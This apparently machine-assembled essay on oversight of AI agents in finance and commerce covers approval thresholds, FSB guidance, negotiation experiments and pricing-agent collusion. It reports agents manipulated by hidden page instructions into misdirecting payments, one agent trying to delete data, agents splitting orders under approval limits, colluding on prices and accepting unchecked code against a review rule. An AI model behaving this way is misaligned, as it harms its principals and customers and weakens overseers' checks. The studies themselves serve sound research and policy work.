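The best argument for this view is that asking a person costs a small, known amount, while a bad action can cost a great deal. Suppose an agent pays a company's invoices, and a clerk can check a payment in 30 seconds at a cost of 50 cents. One payment in 1,000 is wrong, the company never recovers a wrong payment, and the clerk spots half of them. Checking a $1,000 payment then saves 50 cents on average, exactly what the check costs, so the company should check payments above $1,000 and let the rest through.

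Nobody knows the error rate of a new agent, however. At one error in 100 payments the threshold should be $100, and at one in 100,000 it should be $100,000. If an agent makes n independent payments without an error, we can be about 95% confident that its error rate is below 3/n. So it takes 300 correct payments to show with that confidence that the rate is below 1%, and 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. This favours starting with a low threshold and raising it as the record grows. If the developer changes the model, much of the counting has to start again.

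Reversible actions need less approval. If a hotel allows free cancellation for 24 hours, a person can review the agent's bookings each evening instead of approving each one beforehand. A cryptocurrency transfer usually can't be reversed, and a trader can undo a share purchase only by selling at the new price.

Approval also helps when somebody has deceived the agent. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes tests at a large life insurer in which agents could be manipulated into trying to enter systems they had no permission to use, and one tried to delete data files. A clerk asked to approve the deletion would see the request and have a good chance of refusing it, whatever hidden text had prompted it.

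### What the Financial Stability Board recommends

The most detailed official guidance on human approval comes from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions. Its draft *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), published on 10 June, contains 12 practices for financial firms. In its announcement, the FSB (2026) asked for comments by 22 July and said it did not intend to set an international standard.

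The tenth practice covers human oversight. In the draft, oversight counts as meaningful only if the people responsible have the ability, the authority and the incentive to intervene. The draft suggests that people approve every decision where accuracy matters more than speed, as with health insurance claims. For highly autonomous systems such as agents, it describes a looser arrangement in which people decide how much freedom the system has and set its limits.

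The draft then lists controls that firms can place on agents. They can prohibit some actions and require approval for others, such as high-risk steps or anything outside the agent's original task. For transactions above a value that each firm sets, they can require one or two people to authorise the payment, particularly when the money belongs to customers. They can also keep agents out of payment systems, so that a person has to carry out each payment.

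Several of these controls come from staff management. Banks have long required two signatures on large transfers and given employees access only to the systems they need. The June draft went further and suggested that firms with many agents adapt their personnel controls to treat the agents as "synthetic employees".

The FSB dropped that suggestion from the final version, published on 15 October. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, firms should instead recognise that agents don't reason like humans and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) also reports the final text's warning that agents can act differently when given new tools or prompts. The change makes sense, because two signatures protect a bank when the signers are unlikely to make the same mistake on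 the same payment. Two employees rarely do, but two agents running on one model may well do so.

The final version is stricter about approval. CNA reports that it calls for more intensive oversight in higher-risk uses and for clear, risk-based triggers that make an agent ask a person. The practices are still voluntary. GFMA (2026), a trade association for financial firms, had responded to the draft by asking the FSB to keep the practices based on principles and not to turn its examples into prescriptive rules.

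### What brokers offer their customers

Brokers put the customer in charge of oversight and differ mainly in when the customer can intervene. Besides the controls already mentioned, Robinhood notifies customers of every trade, according to Finder.

| Control | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Public: approval before the agent goes live | A plan that differs from what the customer wants | Bad trades under a plan she approved |
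| Coinbase: caps on trade size and spending | A single order that is far too large | Many poor trades that each fit the caps |
| Robinhood, connected agents: notification of every trade | An error that repeats, if she reads the messages | The first bad trade |
| Robinhood, built-in agents: approval of each trade by default | An order that looks wrong | A bad order that looks sensible, and everything once she turns approval off |

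Suppose a customer puts $5,000 into an account and tells her agent to invest $400 a month in a broad share fund. If the agent takes "broad" to mean a fund of 50 small technology companies, she will catch the mistake when asked to approve the plan before activation, provided the plan names the fund and she knows what it holds. If the agent instead orders $4,000 of the right fund, a cap of $500 per trade will block the order.

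Neither control helps much if the agent buys and resells $400 of the right fund ten times a day, losing $1 each time on the gap between the buying and selling prices. Every order is within the cap. A cap on total spending helps only if it counts purchases without subtracting sales. She would learn of the problem from notifications on the first day, when she has lost $10. If she has muted them and checks her account once a month, she will have lost about $210 by the time she checks.

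Coinbase compares its spending cap to a gift card, which is fair because a cap limits how much a customer can lose without making any particular loss less likely. Robinhood's dedicated accounts have a similar effect, because a connected agent can use only the money the customer puts there. Payment firms' signed mandates combine caps with approval.

These arrangements fall short of the oversight described in the FSB's draft, which assigns monitoring to trained staff who did not design the system. A retail customer has no such training and may be at work when the request arrives.

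### 40,000 approvals a day

Approval becomes much harder when one firm runs many agents. Suppose 5,000 agents each take 400 actions a day, or two million in total. If 2% of those actions exceed the approval threshold, people have to decide on 40,000 requests a day. At 30 seconds each, this takes about 333 hours, so the firm would need 48 people who each review for seven hours a day.

A reviewer can notice an extra zero in thirty seconds, but can't judge in that time whether a company's shares suit a particular customer. If each request took five minutes, the firm would need about 476 reviewers. A sudden fall in prices could also push 20% of actions above the threshold, leaving reviewers with 400,000 requests on the day when delays cost customers most.

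Raising the approval threshold saves labour but lets more orders through without review. Suppose 40,000 orders a day exceed $1,000 but only 4,000 exceed $10,000. Moving the threshold to $10,000 cuts the work to 33 hours a day, which five people can do. But if the other 36,000 orders average $3,000, $108 million a day goes through unreviewed.

Agents can also stay below a threshold by splitting orders. If orders above $1,000 need approval, an agent buying $9,900 of shares can send 11 orders of $900. This needn't be deliberate evasion, because traders routinely split large orders to avoid moving the price. An agent trained to finish tasks quickly might also learn that small orders go through without a wait. The remedy is to apply the threshold to the total over a day or a week and, as with the bakery's spending limit, across all of a principal's agents.

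Reviewers' habit of approving requests is harder to fix. At 30 seconds per request, each reviewer makes 840 decisions a day. If one request in 1,000 is bad, she sees fewer than one bad request a day and is right to approve nearly all the others. She probably reads the 800th request less carefully than the first. If reviewers catch half the bad requests, 20 a day go through with a person's approval on record. That record may protect the firm better than the customer, because it appears to show that somebody checked.

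### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is excessive trust in automated advice. In an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), students monitored a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid noticed 59% of the events it failed to point out, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid recommended something that accurate instruments contradicted, students followed the aid about 65% of the time.

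Expertise reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82% correctly when it was right and about 45% when it was wrong.

People also learn to dismiss frequent requests. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode 49 to 96% of drug safety alerts in computerised prescribing systems. This shows that people often dismiss interruptions when most are unnecessary. The range isn't an error rate, because many of the alerts were probably not worth acting on.

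None of these studies tested people who approve trades by AI agents. Software development is a closer comparison. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that new users of its coding agent let it run without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, which suggests that many had moved from approving each step to watching for trouble. Programmers can usually undo a bad edit, though, so this habit is safer for them than for traders.

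The FSB's draft recommends that firms investigate reviewers who consistently approve what agents propose. A high approval rate alone is a poor test of whether a reviewer is careless. If 999 requests in 1,000 are fine, a careful reviewer and one who approves everything without reading will have almost the same approval rate. Firms could instead add fake bad requests and count how many each reviewer rejects. Airports test their screeners this way, by adding images of weapons to the X-ray pictures they see. This would also give reviewers a reason to stay alert, which fits the draft's advice to reward the quality of their decisions.

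### Approving mandates and exceptions

Breeden doubts that people can realistically approve everything agents do, and suggests that finance may need more advanced ways of governing agents and deciding who answers for them. The 40,000 approvals support her view, and they cover only 2% of what the agents do. The FSB concedes that people can't monitor agents' decisions in real time as the use of agents grows. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* describes the June recommendations as shaped by this limit.

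Defenders of human approval can reply that people should approve mandates and exceptions but not routine actions. For example, if an agent proposes a rule for spotting fraud, bank staff might approve the rule without reviewing each payment it blocks, so that one careful decision covers thousands of actions.

This makes the work manageable. If the firm with 5,000 agents spends ten minutes reviewing each mandate once a month, the reviews take 833 hours a month, or about 40 hours per working day. If one action in 10,000 is also treated as an exception, reviewers receive 200 requests a day, which take another 33 hours at ten minutes each. The total is 73 hours a day instead of 333, and each decision gets 20 times as much time.

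The hard part is then deciding what counts as an exception. One of the FSB's examples is an output that the system gives a low confidence score. That helps when the score reflects the agent's uncertainty, but an agent that has misread its instructions may still give its output a high score. Fixed triggers seem safer, such as a payment to a new recipient, a first purchase of a new type of asset, or a daily total far above the usual one. An ordinary program can check these without using the agent's model, so text that misleads the agent doesn't disable the check.

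Fixed triggers will still miss a bad action that looks routine. They also don't help when thousands of ordinary sales add up to a fall in the market. To prevent that, someone would have to watch total sales and have the authority to halt them.

### Firms that wait while their rivals don't

A firm that waits for people to approve what its agents do has higher costs than one that doesn't. At 50 cents per check, 40,000 approvals a day cost $20,000, or about $84 a month for each agent. Few customers would probably pay that much, since most add-on tools for Robinhood's agents cost $30 a month or less. If 5,000 customers do the approving themselves, each spends only four minutes a day on eight requests, which helps to explain why brokers ask them to do it.

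In fast markets, the delay caused by human approval matters more than the wages of the people who give it. If a share is briefly ten cents too cheap, a rival's agent will have bought it long before a person has read the approval request. High-frequency trading firms have therefore never had people approve individual orders, and rely on tests, limits and kill switches instead. People are unlikely to keep approving individual trades where speed decides who makes the profit. A company that orders office chairs, by contrast, loses nothing by waiting ten minutes for approval.

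According to PYMNTS, the FSB's final report lists reduced competitiveness as a risk of not adopting AI. Firms can easily use the same reason to loosen approval requirements, and voluntary practices do little to stop them. A firm has good reason to check actions that could ruin it, but less reason to check those that would mainly harm others.

A binding rule would apply equally to rivals, and it would be least disruptive for large, irreversible actions that aren't urgent. Since October 2024, UK law has let a bank with reasonable grounds to suspect fraud hold a payment for up to four business days while it makes enquiries. Regulators could similarly require a person's approval before an agent sends a large sum to a new recipient, since an hour's wait would rarely harm the customer.

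## Whether agents do what the people they act for want

Holding a retail customer responsible for her agent is reasonable only if she can roughly predict what the agent will do and notice when it does something else. If she can, existing rules may need little more than good records; otherwise, the case for making developers liable or requiring human approval is stronger. People who want to redesign markets also worry that even faithful agents can do harm together.

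### Four ways to get the wrong hotel room

Suppose a traveller tells her agent to book a hotel room in Lisbon for at most $150 a night. She forgets to mention what matters most, that she uses a wheelchair, and the agent books a room up two flights of stairs.

Suppose her instruction was complete. The agent might still misread the limit and book a room for $140 plus $25 in taxes. A hotel might steer the agent to its rooms by inventing awards or hiding a command to the agent in its web page. Or the agent might pick a $148 room over an equally good one at $120 because the more expensive hotel pays the agent's developer a commission.

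The traveller is disappointed each time, but the remedies differ. A better conversation beforehand would have brought up the wheelchair, and a simple program that adds up the bill would have caught the taxes, but neither would have revealed the commission.

### Instructions that leave out what matters

One of the few experiments with real goods is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025, 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office each received a $100 budget and spent less than ten minutes telling Claude what they wanted to buy and sell. Claude agents then posted offers and haggled on the messaging app Slack for a week without consulting anyone. They struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees handed over the goods.

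Participants were broadly satisfied, but one agent bought its principal the same snowboard he already owned. It had judged his taste correctly but did not know he had the board.

Instructions can also fail when they describe a method but the principal cares about a result. Lopez-Lira (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, put language models into a simulated stock market and gave them roles such as value investor, momentum trader (who buys what has been rising) and market maker. The agents understood the market and kept to their roles, even when doing so lost them money. He concludes that such models try to follow instructions accurately and don't inherently try to maximise profit.

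In one of his examples, a share pays a dividend of $1.40 and the interest rate is 5%, so an agent values the share at $28 ($1.40 divided by 0.05). Suppose a woman saving for her pension tells her agent to buy shares that are rising, and this one climbs from $29 to $35. An obedient agent keeps buying, even though it can calculate the $28 value. If the price returns to $28, she loses $7 on every share bought at the top. The agent would then have followed her instruction but worked against her goal of saving for a pension.

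Obedience has advantages too. An investor who buys unpopular shares often has to hold them through losses, and an agent that abandoned her strategy after a bad month would be useless to her. A mandate also can't limit an agent that overrides it whenever its own analysis disagrees. It is probably safest to state the purpose and a stopping point along with the method, such as an instruction to stop buying once the price is 10% above the agent's estimate of the share's value.

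### Mistakes with clear instructions

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents respect a spending limit, one of the clearest instructions a person can give. Agents running on nine models haggled in pairs over 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and property, in about 20,000 negotiations. The buyer's agent had a maximum budget, and the seller's agent had orders not to sell below wholesale cost.

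Agents running on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, exceeded the customer's budget in about 12% of cases, compared with 6% for GPT-3.5 and under 5% for the other seven models. Good bargainers weren't always the most reliable. OpenAI's o3 got the best prices overall but exceeded the budget in 2.7% of cases, compared with 0.4% for the much weaker GPT-4o-mini. Agents overspent only when the budget was below the retail price, so the customers at risk were those with the least money.

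Newer models almost never make a similar mistake. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts between agents using models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Each agent had instructions to refuse any contract that would lose it money. With the weakest model from each company, one side accepted such a contract in 19.2% of negotiations. This fell to 0.6% with the middle models and to zero with the best ones, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max.

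Many people will still use cheap models, but this failure is easy to fix with an ordinary program. Liang and Xu recommend an automatic profit check for weaker models, and a similar check on the final price would stop a shopping agent from overspending.

An agent's poor choices are harder to catch when they stay within the budget. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop that displays eight products. In some tests the products were identical except that one was slightly cheaper or better rated. GPT-4.1 missed the cheaper product about 9% of the time when the gap was small, and Claude Sonnet 4 missed a product rated 0.1 stars higher 28.7% of the time. Picking at random would miss the best product 87.5% of the time. Missing a 1% discount on a $20 product in 9% of purchases costs, on average, less than two cents a purchase.

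The order of products on the page can cost buyers much more. When the researchers shuffled the products, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all favoured the top row. Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row as when it was in the bottom right corner. When Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1 did the shopping, a seller whose product moved up from the bottom row could roughly double its price without losing sales. Telling the agents to ignore position barely helped.

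Newer models made fewer mistakes in the simple tests, but updates can change an agent's habits. Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred the bottom row in its preview version and the top row in its official release. A customer who has learned her agent's weaknesses may therefore have to relearn them after an update.

Allouah and colleagues show that agents respond to things their principals don't care about. They didn't compare the agents with human shoppers, who also favour the top of a page, so their results don't show whether the principals would have chosen better themselves.

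### Agents steered by the other side

Sellers can learn these habits and exploit them. In *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft Research simulation, agents chose restaurants and building contractors for up to 100 customers from as many as 300 businesses. A customer might want crispy flautas, outdoor seating and live music, and a restaurant that lacked even one of these was worth nothing to her.

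In one set of tests, a business tried to win customers with fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about its rivals or text disguised as a system instruction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted virtually all of these tactics. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them too, although Gemini was somewhat vulnerable to a fake emergency instruction. Fake instructions often led GPT-4o and two small open models to send every payment to the cheating business.

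Resistance to the attacks varied widely between models in use at the same time. Even the good results are only modest evidence of safety, because the researchers tried five fixed attacks, while a seller who earns money from each success could try thousands of variations.

Sellers can also gain without cheating, by replying quickly. Agents accepted the first offer they received 60 to 100% of the time and hardly ever the third. Taking the first offer is sensible if the offers are equally good, so these rates alone don't prove that customers lost anything. But when the search returned 100 results instead of three, customers' total gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted poor early offers.

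Labels and product descriptions also affect what agents choose. In the mock shop, an "Overall Pick" badge raised a product's chance of selection from 10% to between 20 and 43%, depending on the model, while a "Sponsored" tag lowered it to 8 or 9%. Agents apparently penalize advertised products but favor those the platform recommends, which gives platforms a reason to sell that recommendation or award it to their own products. The researchers also had a second AI system rewrite one product's description to appeal to the agents without inventing any features. Most rewrites made no clear difference, but a quarter produced large gains, including a 24 percentage point increase in a phone cover's share of sales.

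Some of the agents that Zhu and colleagues tested told the seller their principal's budget when asked. The budget was above the retail price, the seller raised its price towards it, and the agents accepted. Discounts also shrank by almost nine percentage points as budgets rose. This is partly because an agent with a small budget can only accept low prices, but a customer would still be wise to give her agent a target price without telling it how much money she has.

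### Developers who profit from the choice

In the early 1980s, American Airlines and United owned the computer systems that most US travel agents used to book flights, and those systems listed their owners' flights ahead of competitors'. US regulators banned the practice in 1984. An AI agent that books flights replaces both the screen that listed them and the travel agent who read it, so a bias in the AI agent would be harder to notice.

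The experiments described here don't test for such conflicts of interest, though the incentive exists. When OpenAI added a checkout to ChatGPT in September 2025, it charged shops a fee on each sale. It said the fee didn't influence product results, which may well be true, but customers have no way to check.

In the Lisbon example, the developer earns a 10% commission of $14.80 on the $148 room, and the traveller pays $28 more than she would have for an equally good room at $120. Any single choice like this is easy to defend, because the more expensive hotel might have slightly better reviews. Detecting the bias requires comparing many bookings, and the traveller sees only her own.

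The law already deals with this problem when the agent is a person. Human agents generally owe their principal a duty of loyalty, which forbids them from taking secret commissions. Software isn't an agent in this legal sense, and its developer will usually say they only supplied a tool. Lawmakers could place the duty on developers, either by banning payments that influence an agent's choices or by requiring the customer's informed consent to them.

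A ban would have drawbacks. After the UK stopped financial advisers from taking commission on new retail investments at the end of 2012, advisers charged fees instead, and many people with small savings went without advice. Developers of free shopping agents might likewise start charging for them. Disclosure has fewer drawbacks but is weaker, because a traveller who reads that the developer "may receive a fee" doesn't learn that the arrangement cost her $28.

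A developer may also serve both sides, as Anthropic did when Claude acted for every buyer and every seller. Human estate agents who represent both parties to a sale commonly need both parties' consent, because they can't get the highest price for the seller and the lowest for the buyer. Separate copies of a model can still bargain hard against each other. But a developer that earned most of its money from merchants would have a reason to train its agents to sell better than they buy, so a duty of loyalty should cover training as well as commissions. Even then, the duty wouldn't guarantee that a loyal agent negotiates well.

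### One bicycle at two prices

Anthropic secretly ran three other versions of its market alongside the real one. In two of them, it gave each participant an even chance of having Claude Opus 4.5, then its best model, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, as their agent. The same seller's broken folding bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and for $38 when Haiku did.

If a seller would accept $30 and a buyer would pay up to $100, a sale creates a surplus of $70, and the price determines how they split it.

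| Outcome | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus sells for $65 | $35 | $35 | $70 |
| Haiku sells for $38 | $62 | $8 | $70 |
| Buyer's agent breaks her limit and pays $105 | –$5 | $75 | $70 |
| The agents fail to agree | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The price is 42% lower with Haiku, but the seller's gain is 77% lower, so comparing prices understates how much a weak agent costs the seller. Zhu and colleagues found that when the buyer used DeepSeek-R1, sellers with a weaker model received 7 to 14% less than sellers who also used DeepSeek-R1. They also found that buyers with a weaker model paid 1 to 2% more. These figures come from 39 negotiations with an average price above $1 million, so a few expensive properties probably have a large effect on them.

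The bicycle was an extreme case. Across all items, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller for the same item, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are still substantial, since the median item cost $12. If both sides upgrade from Haiku to Opus, the two effects almost cancel and the price rises by 23 cents. Even so, each side has a reason to upgrade, and if both do, the developer collects a higher fee from each.

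Businesses have more to gain than their customers from upgrading to a better agent. Suppose the better agent costs an extra $20 a month and the differences in Anthropic's market hold elsewhere. A shopper would need to haggle over nine purchases a month to recover the cost, while a shop with 10,000 sales a month would gain $26,800.

Some of a strong agent's advantage comes from increasing the total gain rather than taking a larger share of it. In the supply negotiations, pairs of the best models achieved 98.9% of the possible joint gain, compared with 91.0% for pairs of the weakest. Opus users in Anthropic's experiment also made about two more deals each than Haiku users, although they may have taken some of those deals from Haiku users.

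A model's general ability is also an imperfect guide to how well it bargains. When Liang and Xu had the three companies' best models negotiate against each other, Alibaba's kept only 27% of the joint gain when selling, while Google's kept 48%. A small supplier that chose Alibaba's model for its good scores on other tests would have no reason to expect such a low share. This result qualifies Anthropic's finding, which was based only on models from one company.

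### Whether good instructions can make up for a weaker model

The evidence conflicts on whether people's instructions to their agents matter. In Anthropic's market, people who told their agents to bargain hard didn't get significantly better prices. But Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, found that instructions mattered when every agent ran on the same model, GPT-4o-mini. They recruited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for agents, which then held about 120,000 negotiations over a chair, a tenancy and a job.

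Agents instructed to be warm reached more deals but got less out of each one, while dominant agents got more. Prompt injection was also effective, so some participants were evidently willing to hack the other side's agent. Liang and Xu found an even larger effect from how much each agent valued a later deal compared with an immediate one. Among the factors the experiment varied, differences in this value accounted for 90% of the variation in how the agents split the surplus.

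These results may be compatible. Anthropic had only 69 participants, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. An instruction to be tough is also vaguer than a number that both agents can use in their calculations. A company that has tested hundreds of instructions could then have an advantage over a customer who types one sentence, even if both use the same model.

### Whether the losers can tell

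Anthropic asked participants to rate the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, without knowing which was which. Anthropic warns that people with weaker agents might not realise they are worse off.

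The sample is too small to show that people can't tell the difference. The preference for Opus would have been statistically significant only if at least 20 of the 28 had chosen it, so the study could have missed even a fairly strong tendency to notice.

A better reason to expect that losers won't notice is that real customers can never compare four sets of results, as these participants could. A woman who sells her bicycle for $38 doesn't know that it sold for $65 in another version of the market.

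She could try two agents in turn, but if the prices of similar goods typically vary by about $10 around their average, she would need about 260 purchases with each to have an 80% chance of detecting a $2.45 difference between them. A large retailer can run that test in a day, while most people would need years. Holding principals responsible for their agents is therefore much more reasonable for firms that trade in volume than for ordinary customers.

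### What might help

Better questions would reduce omissions. An agent could ask the customer to choose between a cable that costs $8 and has 4.5 stars and one that costs $10 and has 4.7 stars. It would learn more from her choice than from being told that price matters to her. It could also ask what she already owns. But each question uses up some of the time the agent was supposed to save, and even complete answers don't protect her from the other failures. When Allouah and colleagues told agents to prioritise price, the agents gave more weight to price and less to badges, but they still favoured products in certain positions on the page.

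Human approval could stop an agent from buying a second snowboard, but it rarely helps when the price is a few dollars too high, because the customer doesn't know what a better agent would have paid.

Independent tests can reveal patterns in an agent's choices that no single customer could see. Allouah and colleagues propose public dashboards that show how each shopping agent responds to price, ratings, position and endorsements. A tester could also offer an agent two equally good hotels, then switch which one pays the developer a commission. If the agent's choices follow the commission, the developer would need to explain why. A duty of loyalty would be hard to enforce without such tests.

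Testers would need to repeat their tests after every update. They would also need to vary the tests and keep some secret, because a developer could train its agent to recognise them, much as Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests. Publishing the full results would help sellers exploit an agent's habits, so it might be sensible to publish only the overall scores and give the details to developers and regulators.

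Trading agents need a different test, because profits are a poor measure of skill. If an agent beats a share index by an average of two percentage points a year, but its results typically differ from that average by ten points, testers would need about a century of returns to rule out luck with reasonable confidence. They can learn much more quickly whether the agent stays within its mandate, how much it spends on trading and whether it stops when told to.

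How well the agents appear to do also depends on the benchmark, and Bansal and colleagues used several. When the leading models had to search for themselves, they beat a random choice among restaurants that served the right dishes, but not a random choice among restaurants that met all of the customer's requirements. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result when the researchers gave them the three best matches. The agents' main weakness was therefore in finding suitable restaurants.

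The most useful benchmark for a customer is what she would have done herself, but this is the comparison with the least evidence. Anthropic compared two models but didn't run a market in which employees did their own haggling. Many people would happily use an agent that paid $2.45 too much but saved them half an hour.

### Lasting use with real money

Anthropic, which developed the agents, ran its market for a week with employees who had volunteered. They had little reason to cheat each other, and the company had given them the money. The restaurants and customers in Magentic Marketplace never learned from experience, so a restaurant that disappointed a customer didn't lose her future business.

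Results could improve or worsen as sellers, customers and developers gain experience. Sellers would keep rewriting their descriptions until the most popular agents preferred their products. But customers would abandon agents that made obvious mistakes, and developers would fix those mistakes to win customers back. Duplicate snowboards would probably become rare and small overpayments would probably persist, because customers complain only about losses they can see.

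The failure rates don't apply directly to commercial systems either. Liang and Xu deliberately left out the approval rules and cost databases that surround real purchasing agents, so their 19.2% is the failure rate for the weaker models without those protections. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o estimate the wholesale costs and decide whether the two sides had reached a deal, which may have introduced errors.

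A brokerage or marketplace could learn more by randomly assigning consenting customers to different agents, with a control group who trade or shop for themselves. After a year it could compare what each group paid and earned, and how many purchases each returned. Robinhood, with over 150,000 agent accounts, probably has enough customers for such a trial, but nobody seems to have published one.

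## Whether pricing agents collude, and what would prove it

A shop owner whose agent keeps prices high may be getting what she asked for while her customers overpay, so no test of the agent's loyalty to her would reveal the harm. If her competitors' agents also charge high prices, the agents may be colluding, or each may be bad at pricing. Customers can't tell which from the price, but competition law treats the two cases very differently.

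### From trial-and-error learners to language models

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), the economist Emilio Calvano and three colleagues had simple learning programs compete on price in a simulated market. The programs used Q-learning, a kind of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of the estimated profit from each price in each situation. They couldn't exchange messages, and nobody told them to cooperate. After hundreds of thousands of rounds, they usually charged well above the competitive price. When the researchers forced one program to undercut the other, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the high price.

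Few firms could wait for such a result, since a shop that changes its price once a day would need more than 1,000 years to complete 500,000 rounds. A language model doesn't need this training because it has already learned a good deal about business from text. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, first released in 2024, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had two GPT-4 agents compete for 300 rounds. Each agent saw past prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote notes to itself for the next round.

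Prices settled above the competitive level, and the wording of the prompt made a large difference. All agents were told to maximise long-run profit, but those also warned not to undermine profitability charged more than those reminded that lower prices usually increase sales. When the researchers inserted worries about price wars into an agent's notes, the agent set higher prices.

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with a newer model, DeepSeek-V3.1, and found a weaker effect in the same direction. With the first wording, 76% of 21 runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% ended above the monopoly price. With the second, 29% ended above the competitive price.

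### A scale from competition to monopoly

These experiments use the same market, in which a unit costs $1 to make, the competitive price is about $1.47 and the monopoly price is about $1.93. The price index places other prices on a scale between those two. It is the actual price minus the competitive price, divided by the monopoly price minus the competitive price. At a price of $1.81, the index is $0.34 divided by $0.46, or 0.74.

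A negative index means that sellers charge less than the competitive price. An index above 1 means that they charge more than the monopoly price, and so earn less together than they could. Profits level off as prices approach the monopoly price, so at $1.81 two sellers already get about 92% of the extra profit that the monopoly price would bring them.

### Patience, more sellers and unlike algorithms

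Most of these early experiments used identical or nearly identical agents, but real sellers differ. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested how much such differences matter, mainly with agents running on the open model DeepSeek-R1. They told some agents to maximise profit over a long period and others to consider only the present.

The two cable shops show why patience matters. If both charge $8, a shop that drops to $7 earns $4 more that day. If its rival then charges $6 for good, the first shop earns $4 a day less than if both had stayed at $8. It will therefore keep its price at $8 if it values a dollar of profit on any day at more than half as much as a dollar the day before.

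| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| One patient agent, one that cares only about the present | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on its rival's past prices | 7% |
| Patient agent and a Q-learner that keeps learning | 8% |
| Patient agent and a Q-learner that has stopped learning | 2% |
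| Two patient agents on a larger and a smaller model | 21% |

A higher monopoly price may explain the result for three agents. In the market Calvano used, the monopoly price is 31% above the competitive price with two sellers and 46% above it with three. If the market here is similar, two and three agents raised prices by roughly the same share of the possible increase, although three took longer to settle. With five agents, coordination failed.

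Coordination also failed between different kinds of algorithms. A language model and a Q-learner didn't reach a lasting high price within 1,000 rounds, apparently because the Q-learner couldn't interpret the language model's attempts to cooperate. This fits a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose only where all local competitors had adopted pricing algorithms. But two language models of different sizes coordinated about as well as identical ones, with the larger model setting a price that the smaller one followed.

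### Choosing quantities and rewriting prompts

In some industries, firms decide how much to produce, and the total determines the price. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, Deshpande and Jacobson (2026) had GPT-4 agents decide how much to produce and how much to invest in lowering their costs. In nine runs with two firms, average prices ranged from 10% to over 80% above the competitive price. In three runs with five firms of unequal size, they were 12% to 32% above it. The four larger firms produced less than they would under competition, while the smallest produced more and sometimes made over twice its competitive profit.

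Deshpande and Jacobson argue that the agents restricted output deliberately. GPT-4 reached the competitive result against a program that always maximised its current profit, and almost always invested close to the best amount. This is good evidence that the agents could compete, but it doesn't show that a firm would have been worse off if it had produced more, because nobody forced one to do so.

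Firms may also let software improve their agents' instructions. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (Tian, 2026), two GPT-5.2 agents shared a prompt that a second model rewrote three times based on their results. Total profit did not change significantly, but prices became steadier and each agent's profit moved closer to the monopoly level.

The paper's title overstates its findings. Only the third rewrite differed significantly from the starting point, and its advice was often to price below the market leader, as competitors do. The second rewrite's advice to "ratchet" prices upward when competitors' prices rose is more worrying, because two sellers with the same prompt could each raise prices in response to the other's increase.

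### Whether collusion survives a change of partner

A competition authority that finds colluding agents might order a firm to replace one of them or remove the incentive to collude. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested both responses, but mainly in a setting without prices. Two agents checked each other's code under a rule that they could accept work only after reading its full log. The log was always too long to fit in the messages they could send, yet they usually earned more by accepting. The paper defined collusion as both agents accepting anyway.

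After researchers told the agents that rewards had stopped, pairs running on three different models still colluded in 56%, 100% and 97% of rounds. When a new agent replaced one of the pair and rewards continued, collusion usually returned within five rounds on two of the models and in half the runs on the third. Erasing both agents' memories ended collusion when there was no reward, and making the rule possible to follow also ended it.

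A separate pilot did involve prices, but in only five markets, all with agents on GPT-6-Luna. In three of them, prices settled in a band around the monopoly price, which the study counted as collusion. After a new agent replaced one of the two sellers, both prices stayed in that band in only 9 of 30 rounds, compared with all 30 when neither seller was replaced. Customers didn't benefit, because the new agents started above the monopoly price. Cahyono concluded that the pilot was not a usable test.

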